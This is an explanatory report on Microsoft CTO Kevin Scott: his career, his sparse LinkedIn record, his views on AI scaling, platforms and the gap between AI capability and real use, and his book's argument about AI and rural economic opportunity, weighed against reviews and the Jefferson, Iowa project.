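# Kevin Scott's LinkedIn posts on AI progress and its effects

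## Who is Kevin Scott, and what has he published on LinkedIn?

Kevin Scott (born 1972) is an American software engineer and the chief technology officer of Microsoft. He grew up poor in Gladys, a small community in rural Virginia, and left a doctorate in computer science unfinished before joining Google, where he worked on search and advertising. In 2007 he moved to AdMob, a mobile advertising start-up, and returned to Google when it bought AdMob for $750 million. LinkedIn hired him in February 2011, three months before it went public. According to First Round Review's *How I Structured Engineering Teams at LinkedIn and AdMob for Success*, the site had just passed 100 million users and was adding engineers so fast that new features took longer and longer to reach customers. Scott called it "a sort of harrowing moment". He later ran all of LinkedIn's engineering and operations.

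Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 for $26 billion. In January 2017 it announced that Scott would fill the new post of chief technology officer, reporting to the chief executive, Satya Nadella (Microsoft, 2017). *Microsoft's Tech Chief Talks Artificial Intelligence, Mixed Reality, and Sod Farming* (Vanian, 2019) reported that one of his first jobs was to find out which technologies the company's many business units were using. He made his name in 2019 by leading Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In a podcast interview quoted in a 2023 TIME profile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Scott was "most of the reason why we've wanted to partner with Microsoft". Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023.

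### Models, scaling, platforms and agents

Four terms recur whenever Scott talks about AI, and his own career supplies examples of them.

A model is an AI program that gets its ability from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Scott told the Goldman Sachs analyst Kash Rangan, in a conversation Microsoft published, that he built his first models at Google. For a while he ran the system that predicted how likely a person was to click on an ad. Google's ad auction depended on that prediction because advertisers pay per click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 and its ad has a 1% chance of a click, while another bids $1 and its ad has a 5% chance. Showing the first ad earns two cents on average and the second earns five, so the lower bid should win. The language models behind today's chatbots are far larger and predict the next piece of a text instead of a click, but they are also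 trained on examples.

Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets). This was a gamble in 2019. Albergotti (2023), in *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, explains that earlier kinds of model had stopped improving once they reached a certain size. Transformers, the design OpenAI was betting on, were supposed to keep improving, but nobody had tested that at great size, and a test would cost huge sums. Under Scott's direction, Microsoft built a supercomputer with 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips, which do most of the arithmetic in training. Scaling worked, though Scott said that progress sometimes seemed to slow or stop along the way. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, interviewed him about how much further it can go in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott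 on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*. If the gains from scaling level off, the companies that built the data centres will have more hardware than they can sell uses for.

A platform is a technology on which many other people and companies build their own products, as app makers do on smartphones. The software industry calls a move to a new platform, such as the personal computer, the internet or the smartphone, a platform shift. Scott considers AI another such shift. In May 2023, at Build, Microsoft's yearly conference for software developers, he unveiled tools that let outside developers make their own "copilots", Microsoft's word for AI assistants. When Albergotti asked what people would do with them, he declined to guess: "Platform builders are pretty miserable at answering that question in general." It was a fair answer, because the maker of a platform has to sell it before anyone knows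 what most of the products built on it will be.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with limited human input. A chatbot can suggest a flight for the user to book, while an agent books it for them. The 2023 copilots were a step towards agents, since Microsoft planned to connect them to plugins that could book a flight, order a meal or schedule a meeting. Deployment means putting any of these systems to regular use in a real organisation or product.

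### What Scott and Microsoft stand to gain

Scott writes about AI as an executive of a company that profits when people adopt it. Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses and consumers, rents out the computing power that other firms use to build AI products, and has billions of dollars invested in OpenAI. His own reputation also depends on Microsoft's bet on AI, so he has a personal reason to want the sceptics proved wrong. He told Albergotti that anyone making a bet of that size will meet people who think it technically flawed or "a dumb allocation of capital".

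LinkedIn is not a neutral place for Scott to publish either, because his employer, Microsoft, owns it and he used to run its engineering. For a time Microsoft left LinkedIn largely alone. The columnist Foley (2018) noted in *Redmond Magazine* that LinkedIn was still building its own data centres instead of moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, even though LinkedIn's chief executive sat on Microsoft's senior leadership team and its founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board. The two companies have since grown closer. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* that by October 2026 a single executive oversaw the group responsible for LinkedIn, Office, Outlook and Teams.

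He also has interests outside Microsoft. The company's official biography, *Kevin Scott*, lists a seat on the board of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, along with advisory roles at several start-ups and "angel" investments of his own money in young companies. These interests are relevant to anything he writes about entrepreneurs.

How much all this should lower a reader's trust in Scott depends on the claim. He saw the OpenAI partnership and the supercomputer from the inside, so he is about as good a witness as there is to how Microsoft built things. His claims about how much the world needs what Microsoft sells require outside evidence.

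### The LinkedIn record

Scott has one confirmed article on LinkedIn, "Supporting entrepreneurs everywhere", and no confirmed posts. Articles on the site are long, titled texts with their own pages, while posts are short, untitled notes that appear in followers' feeds.

The evidence for the article is a single entry in the running list of items by and about Scott on Microsoft's news site. The entry reads "Kevin Scott on Linked In", followed by the title, with no summary or quotation. The article's occasion and argument are therefore unknown, and the title doesn't establish that it was about AI. The word "Everywhere" may hint at the theme of Scott's later book, that new technology should create opportunity outside the big coastal cities as well as in them, but this is a guess.

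Microsoft's list gives an unreliable date for the article, 18 May 2018. All seven entries on that page of the list carry the same date, including the press release on Scott's appointment, which Microsoft issued on 24 January 2017, and Foley's column, which came out on 26 February 2018. Evidently someone at Microsoft entered a batch of older links that day.

The order of the entries is more helpful than their dates. The LinkedIn article is at the top of the list and the press release is at the bottom. Directly above the press release is a *Seattle Times* profile from May 2017, and Foley's column is two places above that. If the list runs from newest to oldest, Scott published the article between 26 February and 18 May 2018. This is the best available estimate, but it isn't firm, because three items would fall into date order by chance one time in six.

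Microsoft's entries for August 2018 to April 2020 are interviews, podcast appearances and coverage of Scott's book, with nothing from LinkedIn. The list has no entries at all between 5 July 2019 and 3 April 2020, although Microsoft announced the OpenAI investment during those months. The book came out in April 2020, and within a week the list gained a question-and-answer piece by Microsoft, an article in *Fast Company* and an NPR interview.

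Scott also shared his later views outside LinkedIn. At Build in 2023, he spoke on stage and to Albergotti, who writes for the news site Semafor. *Accelerating the AI platform shift* (Parikh and Scott, 2025), which Scott signed with Jay Parikh, another Microsoft executive, appeared on the company's official blog. A talk Scott gave in San Francisco on 1 June 2026 appeared in a Microsoft publication for software builders as *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*. None of these has a confirmed counterpart on LinkedIn.

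Scott may have posted other things on LinkedIn, perhaps often. Press staff choose what goes on a company's news list, and this one is weighted heavily towards outside media (it includes the same *Fortune* interview twice). Short posts are also easy to miss because LinkedIn shows much of its content only to signed-in members. But there is no confirmed text, in full or in quotation, to show what he wrote.

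No press coverage or visible reaction count shows that anything Scott published on LinkedIn was widely discussed. Reporters do cover Microsoft executives' posts there. Ryan Roslansky, the executive in charge of LinkedIn and Office, complained in a 2026 post that employees were sending him "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made text. Windows Central reported on the post in *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"* (2026). Millward also quoted the LinkedIn post in which Roslansky announced his departure. The lack of similar stories about Scott is weak evidence that he uses the site sparingly, or at least uncontroversially.

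### The book and the podcast

Scott has set out his views at length in two other places. The first is *Reprogramming the American Dream*, a book he wrote with Greg Shaw and published in April 2020. Its foreword is by J.D. Vance, who wrote *Hillbilly Elegy* and later became a US senator. The book is about how AI can serve "the interests of everyone, not just the privileged few", according to the summary accompanying Microsoft's recorded conversation among the three men, also titled *Reprogramming the American Dream*. Albergotti calls the book influential but thinks it would have sold more copies had it not appeared just as the COVID-19 pandemic took hold. It came out more than two years before ChatGPT, when most readers had never used a language model.

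The second is *Behind the Tech*, an interview podcast that Scott hosts for Microsoft. It shares its name with a non-profit he founded to profile people who work in technology through photographs and interviews. The podcast had begun by August 2018, when Microsoft Research mentioned it in an interview with him. Its guests have included AI researchers, other scientists, authors and musicians. Sal Khan discussed Khan Academy, the free teaching site he founded, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, according to the episode notes. Scott usually asks the questions, so most episodes reveal more about his interests than his opinions.

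One exception is the episode of 18 February 2025, in which Scott answered listeners' questions. According to the summary by Behind the Tech (2025), the topics included AI's effect on learning, the future of software development, the regulation of AI, and how Scott uses AI in making Japanese tea bowls. In June 2026 it was still the newest of the 74 episodes listed for Microsoft's *Behind The Tech with Kevin Scott*. Neither the book nor the podcast, then, covers the models of the past year and a half. The main sources for Scott's views on those models are talks such as the one in San Francisco, which dealt with the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, often called the capability overhang.

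## What does Scott say about how fast AI is advancing and how it is used?

Scott expects AI models to keep getting more capable, and he thinks people make poor use of the ones they already have. In 2024 he mostly argued that progress would continue. Since 2025 he has talked more about the capabilities people aren't using. The evidence for both views comes from interviews and talks, not from LinkedIn.

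### Why Scott expected scaling to continue

In May 2024, just after his keynote at Build, Scott told Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery that he didn't think larger models had reached diminishing returns.

Scott seems to have meant by this that each generation of models was still worth its price, because tasks that had been too expensive or too fragile became practical and harder ones became possible. His claim can't mean that each extra dollar buys as much improvement as the one before. Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, predict a model's error from its computing power, data and parameters. Under the usual formulas, ten times the computing power cuts the error by roughly the same percentage each time, so every cut costs far more than the last.

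Scott's best evidence was OpenAI's record of predicting its models' abilities. Before the 2019 investment, OpenAI had worked out how it expected abilities to grow with scale and what it would cost to test the next step. Scott told Sequoia Capital in mid-2024 that GPT-3 then came in "on forecast", and so did GPT-4. Two correct forecasts are a short record, but both tests were expensive and could have failed.

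Scott replied to people who saw a slowdown that progress is exponential, but "you only get to sample it every couple of years" because frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) need new supercomputers, which take years to build. Between those samples, he said, engineers tune the existing models and benchmark scores rise slowly, so observers conclude that progress has become linear.

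This reply is hard to check because a real stall would look the same until the next model came out. Scott knew something of what was coming but could share very little of it. In Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024), the transcript of his September conversation with Rangan, he acknowledges this limit after promising "super good stuff", so the investors in the room had to take his word.

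Thompson asked what might stop scaling, and suggested a shortage of data. Scott agreed that finding enough data was already hard. His partial solution was synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. This suits programming, because a computer can check that a generated program compiles and produces a valid output. Thompson objected that much of the work people want AI to do can't be graded automatically. Scott replied that human experts learn from a fairly small set of textbooks and exercises, as he had, so it should be possible to write a curriculum for models too. This is only an analogy, since students also bring years of other experience to their textbooks.

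Scott described himself as a "short-term pessimist, long-term optimist", a phrase Sequoia Capital used to introduce its interview with him. He was talking about the psychology of engineers, not forecasting a slump followed by a boom. Engineers come in every day, find everything broken and get frustrated, but they keep working because they believe the problems are fixable and worth fixing.

Scott's own research taught him not to spend effort improving things that are about to be replaced. As a graduate student he worked on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. He told Thompson about "Proebsting's Law", the researcher Todd Proebsting's joke that work on compiler optimisation doubles the speed of programs every 18 years. Advances in chips were doubling it in about 18 months. Scott wrote a paper on the question and found that progress from compiler optimisation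 was slightly slower than Proebsting's figure.

He later watched Microsoft teams repeat the mistake with AI. They tuned GPT-3 until it did 3% better on some benchmark, called that a success, and then found that GPT-4 had made the work pointless. He advises developers to build products so that they can swap in new models as they arrive.

In *Systems & AI* (February 2026), a transcript of his appearance at a Cisco event, Scott says that AI has advanced faster than he would have predicted and that he still sees no diminishing returns.

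### What he means by a platform

Scott told the venture capital firm a16z that Microsoft sees AI "not as a product and not as a research project" but as a platform. When Thompson asked what kind of platform, Scott agreed that he meant something closer to x86, the family of processor designs behind most personal computers, than to Windows. An x86 chip could run almost any software, and it kept getting cheaper and more powerful, so people could build on it without waiting for its makers to imagine every use.

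With older AI models, a company such as Microsoft might have had a hundred teams, each collecting its own data, choosing an algorithm, training a model for a single job and gathering feedback on it. A large language model does many jobs, so the company can pay for one big training effort and spread the cost over all its products. Large language models also take less skill to use. Scott's first machine-learning program, in 2004, took him six months of reading papers and writing complicated code. He told Rangan that a high-school student could now do the same thing in two hours on a Saturday.

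Scott argues that most developers shouldn't train their own frontier model. He compared it to building a smartphone and its operating system to sell one app. He would rather they look for problems that the newest models have just moved from "impossible" to "hard". He said the first products on any new platform tend to be trivial, and that the next model will probably do the incremental things by itself.

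That is sensible advice, but it also describes a risk. A start-up can lose its business when the model it relies on improves, while the platform's owner gets paid whether or not that happens.

At Build in May 2025, Scott extended the argument to agents, which need to reach other companies' services to do anything for a user. He told Dan Shipper, host of a podcast for the technology publication Every, that agents needed simple open standards like those of the web. His main example was MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. He compared it to HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages.

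The Seattle news site GeekWire compared his call for openness with Microsoft's conduct in the 1990s, when critics accused the company of trying to control the web through its own browser and protocols. Microsoft has since lost most of the browser market. Open standards are good for a company that doesn't control access to the web, and they may well be good for everyone else too.

### The capability overhang

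Shipper also asked why Scott was talking less about scaling than he had the year before. Scott said that few people still needed convincing, and that the models' reasoning had got "a little bit ahead" of the products. He said agents forgot too much between tasks and couldn't access many of the systems they needed.

Late in 2025 he made this point to South Park Commons, a community of technology founders in San Francisco. GeekWire reported that he told them there was a "gigantic capability overhang" and that they should stop waiting for the next breakthrough model. He gave the example of ChatGPT, saying that the model behind it was "pretty old" at launch and that neither he nor his peers foresaw how large the product would become.

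ChatGPT is good evidence that an overhang can exist without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence for Scott's other point, that founders must expect a "grind" of "ugly-looking plumbing stuff" (connecting models to data and other software). Some extra training and a chat window closed much of the gap between what ChatGPT's model could do and what people used it for.

Scott also said that experiments had become so cheap that founders should run many of them and not be "precious about the possibility of failure", according to Microsoft's *Startups can do more right now with AI*. He advised them to choose between open and proprietary models according to the job, to distrust press coverage and investors' interest, which he called "false signal", and to watch whether customers keep using the product.

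The two pieces of advice are consistent. A better model makes tuning unnecessary, as in the GPT-3 story, because tuning only adds skill. Plumbing won't become obsolete in the same way, because no amount of skill gives a model access to a particular customer's records. Scott made a similar point about agents' memory, which he said bigger models wouldn't fix.

### Why use lags behind ability

Scott gave his fullest explanation of the overhang on 1 June 2026, in the San Francisco talk to about 150 developers, founders and journalists. He separated capability from deployment, fast feedback from universal progress, the speed of software from the speed of organisations, and activity from value. (He also separated autonomy from trust, which bears on responsible development.)

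Scott thinks AI is furthest ahead in coding. Yet in the transcript *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality* (2026), he says AI coding tools have spread more slowly than he hoped, even at Microsoft, which has about 100,000 developers. This is believable because it is awkward for him to admit, since Microsoft makes such tools and has good reason to use them.

Other evidence from 2026 supports this, though it also comes from Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) described its IT organisation's move to agents as an "evolution" that began with early experiments. In *Microsoft wants to tackle the biggest issue for UK AI adoption*, Hellard (2026) reported on the company's efforts in Britain and named confidence as the main obstacle. Neither is an independent measurement of use, and Scott did not quantify the overhang in either of his 2026 talks.

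**Feedback loops and progress elsewhere.** Scott recalled that Altman phoned him some years ago to say that GPT could write code and that it worked 35% of the time. A programmer with that success rate would be poor, but code is easy to test, so a computer can run ten attempts and keep one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the true figure is lower.

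The same checks help train the next model. Ordinary development tools show whether the code compiles, and models write tests to see whether it does what the user asked. Experts teach the model which of several working versions is better written, and developers who use the product give more feedback.

Now suppose a model proposes ten particle physics experiments, and 35% of its ideas are good. The list is just as likely to contain a good one, but no automatic check can identify it. Specialists have to set up each experiment and wait for time on expensive, oversubscribed equipment. The results reach later models mostly through published papers. The physics model may wait years for feedback that a coding model can get in minutes. Scott argues that models can already think of experiments, and that having more ideas doesn't make the equipment run faster.

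Scott mentioned accurate simulators as a possible workaround. They should help wherever physicists already know the rules well. But a simulator built on known rules can't replace an experiment meant to find where those rules fail.

**Software and organisations.** Scott builds many prototypes from scratch, without constraints, but most companies have to satisfy regulators and work with old systems that agents can't access. When AI speeds up one step, the next one becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a new feature takes 100 days to reach customers, and programmers spend 30 of those writing code. If agents write the code ten times faster, the feature still takes 73 days. In the February talk, Scott agreed with his interviewer that code review had already become a bottleneck.

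Habit also slows the adoption of new tools. Scott called himself a "grumpy old man" who often refuses when someone suggests one. He thinks it's reasonable for people who are good at their jobs to want a lot of proof before they change how they work.

**Activity and value.** Scott worries that developers will mistake the pleasure of making things quickly for usefulness. On a flight back from Japan the day before the talk, he used AI to write an app that generates memes to annoy his two teenage children. He got through about 65 pull requests (batches of proposed changes to a program), but said the result was "valueless" apart from his own enjoyment. In February he had admitted that he had never found a good definition of engineers' productivity in some 25 years of managing them, so it isn't clear what companies should measure instead of activity.

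### How his forecasts have turned out

Scott's boldest forecast, that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis before a mathematician did, came true in November 2026. He had told Thompson in 2024 that he had a bet on it with several people. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Scott expected the proof to be "mind-boggling" and thought the computer would probably need human help.

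On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with its model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

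Scott deserves to win the bet. Someone on the other side could object that a mathematician proved the result with a computer's help, but Scott had predicted both the collaboration and the complexity. The result also fits his account of feedback, since Lean checks proofs automatically, much as tests check code. But it supports his optimism more than his explanation for it, because it doesn't show how much of the ability came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

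In June 2024, Scott said that GPT-4 performed like a high-school student on advanced exams and that coming models could pass PhD qualifying exams. Windows Central's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott says early previews of newer AI models surpass... GPT-4's reasoning* shows that he was partly reporting on models he had already seen. AI has since gone well beyond qualifying exams, at least in mathematics. Those exams test whether a student is ready to begin research, and Claude has helped to settle the best-known question in the field.

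In May 2025, Scott predicted to Shipper that within a year people would hand agents long jobs and come back later for the results. This happened in coding. By February 2026, the most ambitious teams at Microsoft had so many agents at work that the teams' own attention limited how much they could do. It is less clear whether the prediction came true outside coding, and in June Scott was still describing company systems that agents couldn't access.

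Every's *Microsoft's CTO on How to Build Enduring Businesses in the AI Era* (2024) reported Scott's hope that within two to three years a model could "synthesize a Kevin Scott" and do his job. That period ends in May 2027. No model has taken over his job yet, and by June 2026 he was calling full autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream", at least where rules require human oversight. He partly wanted to get rid of the annoying parts of the job, which is much easier to achieve.

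According to TechSpot, Scott predicted in a March 2025 episode of the investment podcast 20VC, *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World* (2025), that AI will generate 95% of code by 2030, with humans remaining the authors. Even if he is right, that percentage will measure activity and, by the standard he set in June 2026, give little indication of whether the code was worth writing.

### How long will the overhang last?

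Some of what Scott calls overhang may just be unreliability. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the investor Pat Grady described a "98/2 rule", in which companies automate most of a task quickly but struggle with the last couple of per cent, which they need before they can trust the system to work alone. Scott thought closing that gap would take both better models and better products. A customer who holds back for this reason isn't wasting the model's ability, because the model can't yet do the whole job, though scaling could fix that.

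Cost also limits how much developers use AI. Scott said in February that the Microsoft teams that make full use of coding agents spend about $150,000 a year on running the models, and that only a "tiny slice" of developers have that kind of access. Cheaper computing would give more developers access, even if their habits didn't change.

The bigger challenge to Scott's view is that agents may soon connect old systems themselves. That work is largely writing software, which is what agents do best. An agent can write a connection between two databases, test it, and fix whatever fails, and Scott expects the fastest progress in closed loops like this. He also said in June 2026 that the agentic coding he was doing hadn't been possible the previous November. At that rate, a backlog that looks like years of work could shrink in months.

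Scott argued that bigger models alone won't remove these obstacles. He saw "no silver bullet" and expected the work ahead to be organisational and societal as well as technical. His argument is stronger against people who are counting on bigger models than against people who expect agents to do the integration. He is probably too pessimistic about legacy software, but an agent that can write the link to a hospital's records still can't decide whether the hospital should give it access, and someone has to persuade the staff to use it. Scott himself still writes code in vi, a text editor he calls "extremely antiquated", although he knows Microsoft's modern editor would serve him better.

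## Who does Scott think can gain from AI, and on what conditions?

Scott thinks nearly anyone can gain from AI, including people in small towns like the one he left, if they can get the tools and learn to use them. He made this case at length in *Reprogramming the American Dream* and has repeated most of it in interviews since. On LinkedIn, only the title of "Supporting entrepreneurs everywhere" touches on the subject, and the title alone isn't enough to tell whether the article is consistent with the book.

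### The third story

Scott proposes that AI can create opportunity for rural and heartland workers as well as urban professionals, though he expects it to disrupt employment for generations. According to Microsoft's description of the book, people usually tell two other stories about AI. In one, rural and heartland workers with "20th century skills" steadily lose their jobs. In the other, urban professionals become more productive and live more conveniently.

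Scott's reasoning starts from scarcity. In her review of the book for the journal *Information & Culture*, Christine Wolf of IBM Research quotes his complaint that Americans fight over how to divide resources too small to solve the problem. He calls such problems zero-sum, meaning one person's gain is another's loss. If a town's doctors have a fixed number of hours, seeing one patient sooner makes another wait. If AI took over part of the doctors' work, they would have more hours for patients. Scott adds that AI "isn't a miracle" and can't solve problems of this size alone.

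Scott thinks small firms can gain from AI because the tools keep getting cheaper and easier to use. He again cites his six-month machine-learning project at Google. In Microsoft's *A conversation with Kevin Scott, author of "Reprogramming the American Dream"*, he said a motivated high-school student could now do the same project in "maybe a weekend". By 2024 he had lowered his estimate to two hours.

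This matters more to a small firm than to a big one, as an invented example shows. A system that spots dry patches in a field might save a farm $10,000 a year in water and fertiliser. If the system costs $200,000 to build, one farm needs 20 years to earn the money back, while a company with 40 farms needs six months. If it costs $5,000, the single farm also earns the money back in six months.

The book describes a real farm of this kind. Tobacco had supported the country around Gladys for centuries, and when it declined, the Bass brothers turned to growing sod, or turf for lawns. Scott's co-author, Greg Shaw, described their farm in Getting Smart's *Greg Shaw on Reprogramming the American Dream* (2020). Satellite positioning already guided the cultivation, and drones could photograph spots that lacked water or had pests, so that the farmers could treat only those. One of the sons had gone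 to study computer science nearby and planned to train AI systems to survey his father's land. Shaw expected people anywhere to build such "very narrow" applications for their own needs.

It is a good example because the person with the problem also understands the field. It shows less about employment, since a farm that uses less water and pesticide doesn't necessarily hire anyone. For evidence on jobs, Scott looks to Germany's *Mittelstand*, the small and medium-sized firms that use automation to make leading products for narrow markets. His American example is the glasses company Warby Parker, an odd choice for a book about rural revival because the company is from New York.

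### What happens to the jobs

Scott accepts that automation replaces jobs, but his book offers two replies, according to *Local Boy Makes Code*, Mullin's (2020) review for the Richmond Fed's magazine. One is that automation frees people for work they may find more fulfilling. The other is that AI itself needs a great deal of human labour to design and train the systems and run the infrastructure.

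The second reply is much less convincing now that one large language model can replace many separately built ones. The infrastructure still needs staff, and he often mentions Microsoft's data centre in Boydton, southern Virginia, which he says has created hundreds of skilled jobs.

He told VEDP, Virginia's economic development agency, that each engineering job there probably creates three to five others, because well-paid people spend money locally. He took the idea from the economist Enrico Moretti's book *The New Geography of Jobs*. The ratio is probably lower in a small town, where people drive elsewhere for much of what they buy. Local people also had trouble getting the jobs. Shaw interviewed staff when the data centre opened and found that they couldn't work out how to hire locally, because the high school had no digital courses and the community college had almost none.

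Scott wants employers to use AI to extend what their workers can do. Wolf quotes his warning that no business thrives for long "by just optimizing its costs". *Keeping the Dream Alive* (Hackford, 2020), an account of his talk at the Computer History Museum, gives the example of a call centre where AI handles rote requests and people take the calls that need empathy. He may be right that this is better business, but a company can follow his advice and still reinvest everything it saves in different workers in a different city.

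Scott's favourite historical comparison is the steam engine. The early gains went to people who had the capital to buy engines or the expertise to build and run them, and many workers lost out before engines became tools that everyone could use. He thinks AI could follow the same pattern, and that the remedy is to spread access early. He told Microsoft's interviewer that he had "infinite amounts of faith" in what people in small communities would do with AI.

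Access to AI may not be enough to spread its gains, because a cheap tool is just as cheap for a competitor in Chicago, who may also have more customers and an easier time borrowing money. Tom Vander Ark, who interviewed Shaw for Getting Smart, worried that AI inherently concentrates wealth. Shaw replied with two proposals from other people, paying individuals for the data that trains AI and a universal basic income, but endorsed neither. The book therefore says little about how to share the gains if access fails to spread them.

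### What he asks of government

Scott wants more from government than technology executives often do. His main proposals, from the book and the interviews he gave about it, are:

- Rural broadband, which he puts first, according to GeekWire's podcast on the book. Shaw said that official figures overstate coverage, and that an area listed as connected might have one square mile of true broadband.
- Computer science and machine learning in middle and high schools. In rural Iowa, Shaw met students whose school offered a single computing course, in their final year.
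- Incentives for venture capitalists to invest outside the usual centres. Scott expects good returns to keep them there once they have started.
- An "AI Apollo program", in which the country would spend some percentage of its GDP on one ambitious goal. He likes the idea of excellent healthcare for everyone at almost no cost. The moon landings produced the modern aerospace industry, he argues, and a new programme could do the same for AI.
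- A strong social safety net. Mullin notes that he is wary of minimum wage laws and of taxes on robots.

He also wants children to see people like themselves in technology jobs, since most children choose among the careers they see around them. He ends the book with Hunter Bass, a school friend's son who earned a degree in computer engineering and found a job he loves in Lynchburg, the big town nearest Gladys.

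Microsoft would gain customers and recruits from computing lessons and broadband, and it runs its own rural broadband programme, Airband, over unused television frequencies. Its commercial interest isn't a reason to reject these measures, because a farm needs a connection to use any company's cloud service.

Reviewers liked the book's stories more than its prescriptions. Wolf found it "thoughtful, reflective" and welcomed the large role it gives to government, but expected some readers to think it idealistic and "tenaciously pro-tech". Michael McLaughlin, in a short notice for the Center for Data Innovation, highlighted Scott's view that rural people don't need protection from technology. Mullin enjoyed the optimism but thought, fairly, that some readers might "tire of such generalities". When VEDP's Stephen Moret asked what the Apollo programme would cost, Scott talked about the moon, healthcare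 and climate change but gave no figure.

Scott doesn't seem to have answered the reviews. Shaw told Vander Ark that he and Scott hadn't much cared what technology writers would think. He preferred the verdict of his father, an Oklahoma oil and gas man, who read a proof and said he thought he understood for the first time what AI was.

### After language models

Scott wrote the book when using AI for a new purpose usually meant training a model. He predicted that getting computers to do things would turn from "a programming task into a teaching task", and said his children, one of them nine, could train an image-recognition model with a tool Microsoft was developing. Language models made this even easier, because users could type a request instead of collecting examples.

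Scott spoke at a *Fortune* conference in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out (Brewster, 2022, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI language models can democratize education*). He had been back to central Virginia and talked to people with "an entrepreneurial mindset". He said they would "absolutely" be able to build AI into their businesses, even without computer science degrees. This was a forecast, as they had not yet done so.

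His remarks on schools were less convincing. Asked about students who cheat, he said that a student has to know the material to get an accurate essay out of a chatbot, and so becomes "the teacher to the model". "Nothing really is changing here," he concluded. This was partly true in 2022, when chatbots made so many mistakes that a careful student had to catch them. But on this argument students learn only because the model makes mistakes, and Scott was also predicting that models would improve. A student can now get a good essay on most school subjects without learning any of the material.

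In Capgemini's *Turning scarcity into abundance*, an interview from about 2025, Scott described what a better model could do for a student. His daughter, a tenth grader with an internship at Stanford, was trying to build a monitor that would estimate blood oxygen from images of the retina. She asked him how a certain kind of neural network worked. He suspected that she had too little data to train one, so he put the problem to an OpenAI research agent on his phone. In five minutes he had 24 citations, a suitable software library and working code. He reckoned the same work would have taken him two days in graduate school.

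The agent saved a lot of time, but Scott knew from experience what to worry about. His daughter is also an unusual beneficiary, because she had an internship at Stanford and a parent who had run machine-learning projects at Google. A teenager in Gladys could use the same agent but probably wouldn't have those advantages.

Scott's views in the Capgemini interview are otherwise close to those in the book. He still wants policymakers to use AI to open up zero-sum areas such as healthcare, and he still doubts that companies can win by replacing people and keeping the savings. He says the markets will eventually reflect this, but doesn't say how long that might take or what happens to the workers in the meantime.

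Scott does put more weight on individual initiative. He agrees with *Superagency*, a book by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, that the most successful employees will be "early and ambitious adopters" of AI tools. Scott says he is a slow adopter himself, though he can be one without much harm. Adopting early is harder than it sounds because it also takes an employer who will pay, and heavy use of coding agents is expensive. Small firms can soon afford last year's AI abilities, but the newest ones go first to companies with money, much as steam engines did.

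Small firms have one advantage that Scott could emphasize more. The old systems and settled habits that slow large companies are much smaller obstacles on a farm with two owners, so the brothers can be using something new within days of deciding to try it.

### What happened in Jefferson

The book's model for training workers is a town in rural Iowa. Mullin's review doesn't name it, but the details match Jefferson, a farming and manufacturing town of about 4,300 people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Big Tech's congressman is betting on Iowa* describes how the project began. Chris Deal, an engineer who had moved back home, persuaded Pillar Technology, a software services company from Ohio, to open an office there. The town already had fast internet and was renovating its centre. In April 2018, 68% of the county's voters approved a bond for a new high school and a career academy. (Mullin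 gives its size as $35 million, the *Monitor* as about $21 million.)

Pillar planned to start with 25 to 35 jobs paying $55,000 to $75,000, in a town where the median household earned just under $45,000. Clay & Milk's *Pillar Technology connects with Silicon Valley leaders to bring tech jobs* (2018) described the path to these jobs: technology classes in high school, a year at community college, then at least six months as an apprentice at Pillar.

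Scott spoke in Jefferson that December, and his family foundation gave $25,000 for scholarships. He said he was writing a book to draw attention to the chance for good jobs in places like Jefferson, according to Greene County News Online's *Silicon Valley execs tell of their plans for Jefferson* (2018). He promised that the office would look "just like any other high tech company" in Silicon Valley, and hoped other towns would copy it. The office opened in September 2019, according to Clay & Milk's *Jefferson takes big leap forward with opening of Forge* (2019).

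Accenture, a multinational consulting firm, bought Pillar in 2018, and its layoffs after the pandemic cut the project short, according to Raccoon Valley Radio. A co-working company later moved into the building. Linc Kroeger, the Pillar executive behind the idea, was still trying to create technology jobs in the town.

David Swenson, an economist at Iowa State University, had warned the *Monitor* that there was "no magic pill" and that communities had to do most of the work themselves, on schools, childcare and internet access. Jefferson had done much of that work but lost the office anyway, because the jobs were with a company whose business had little to do with the town. Scott's German model looks more durable, since a local owner has more reason to stay.

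The Jefferson example doesn't refute Scott's argument about AI, because Pillar was offering ordinary software jobs. One town also can't show whether AI has helped rural places in general. That would take figures comparing AI use and new businesses across rural and urban areas, and across small and large firms, as well as figures on how young people looking for their first jobs have fared. Scott offers none of these in his interviews, where he relies on his own career and people he knows.

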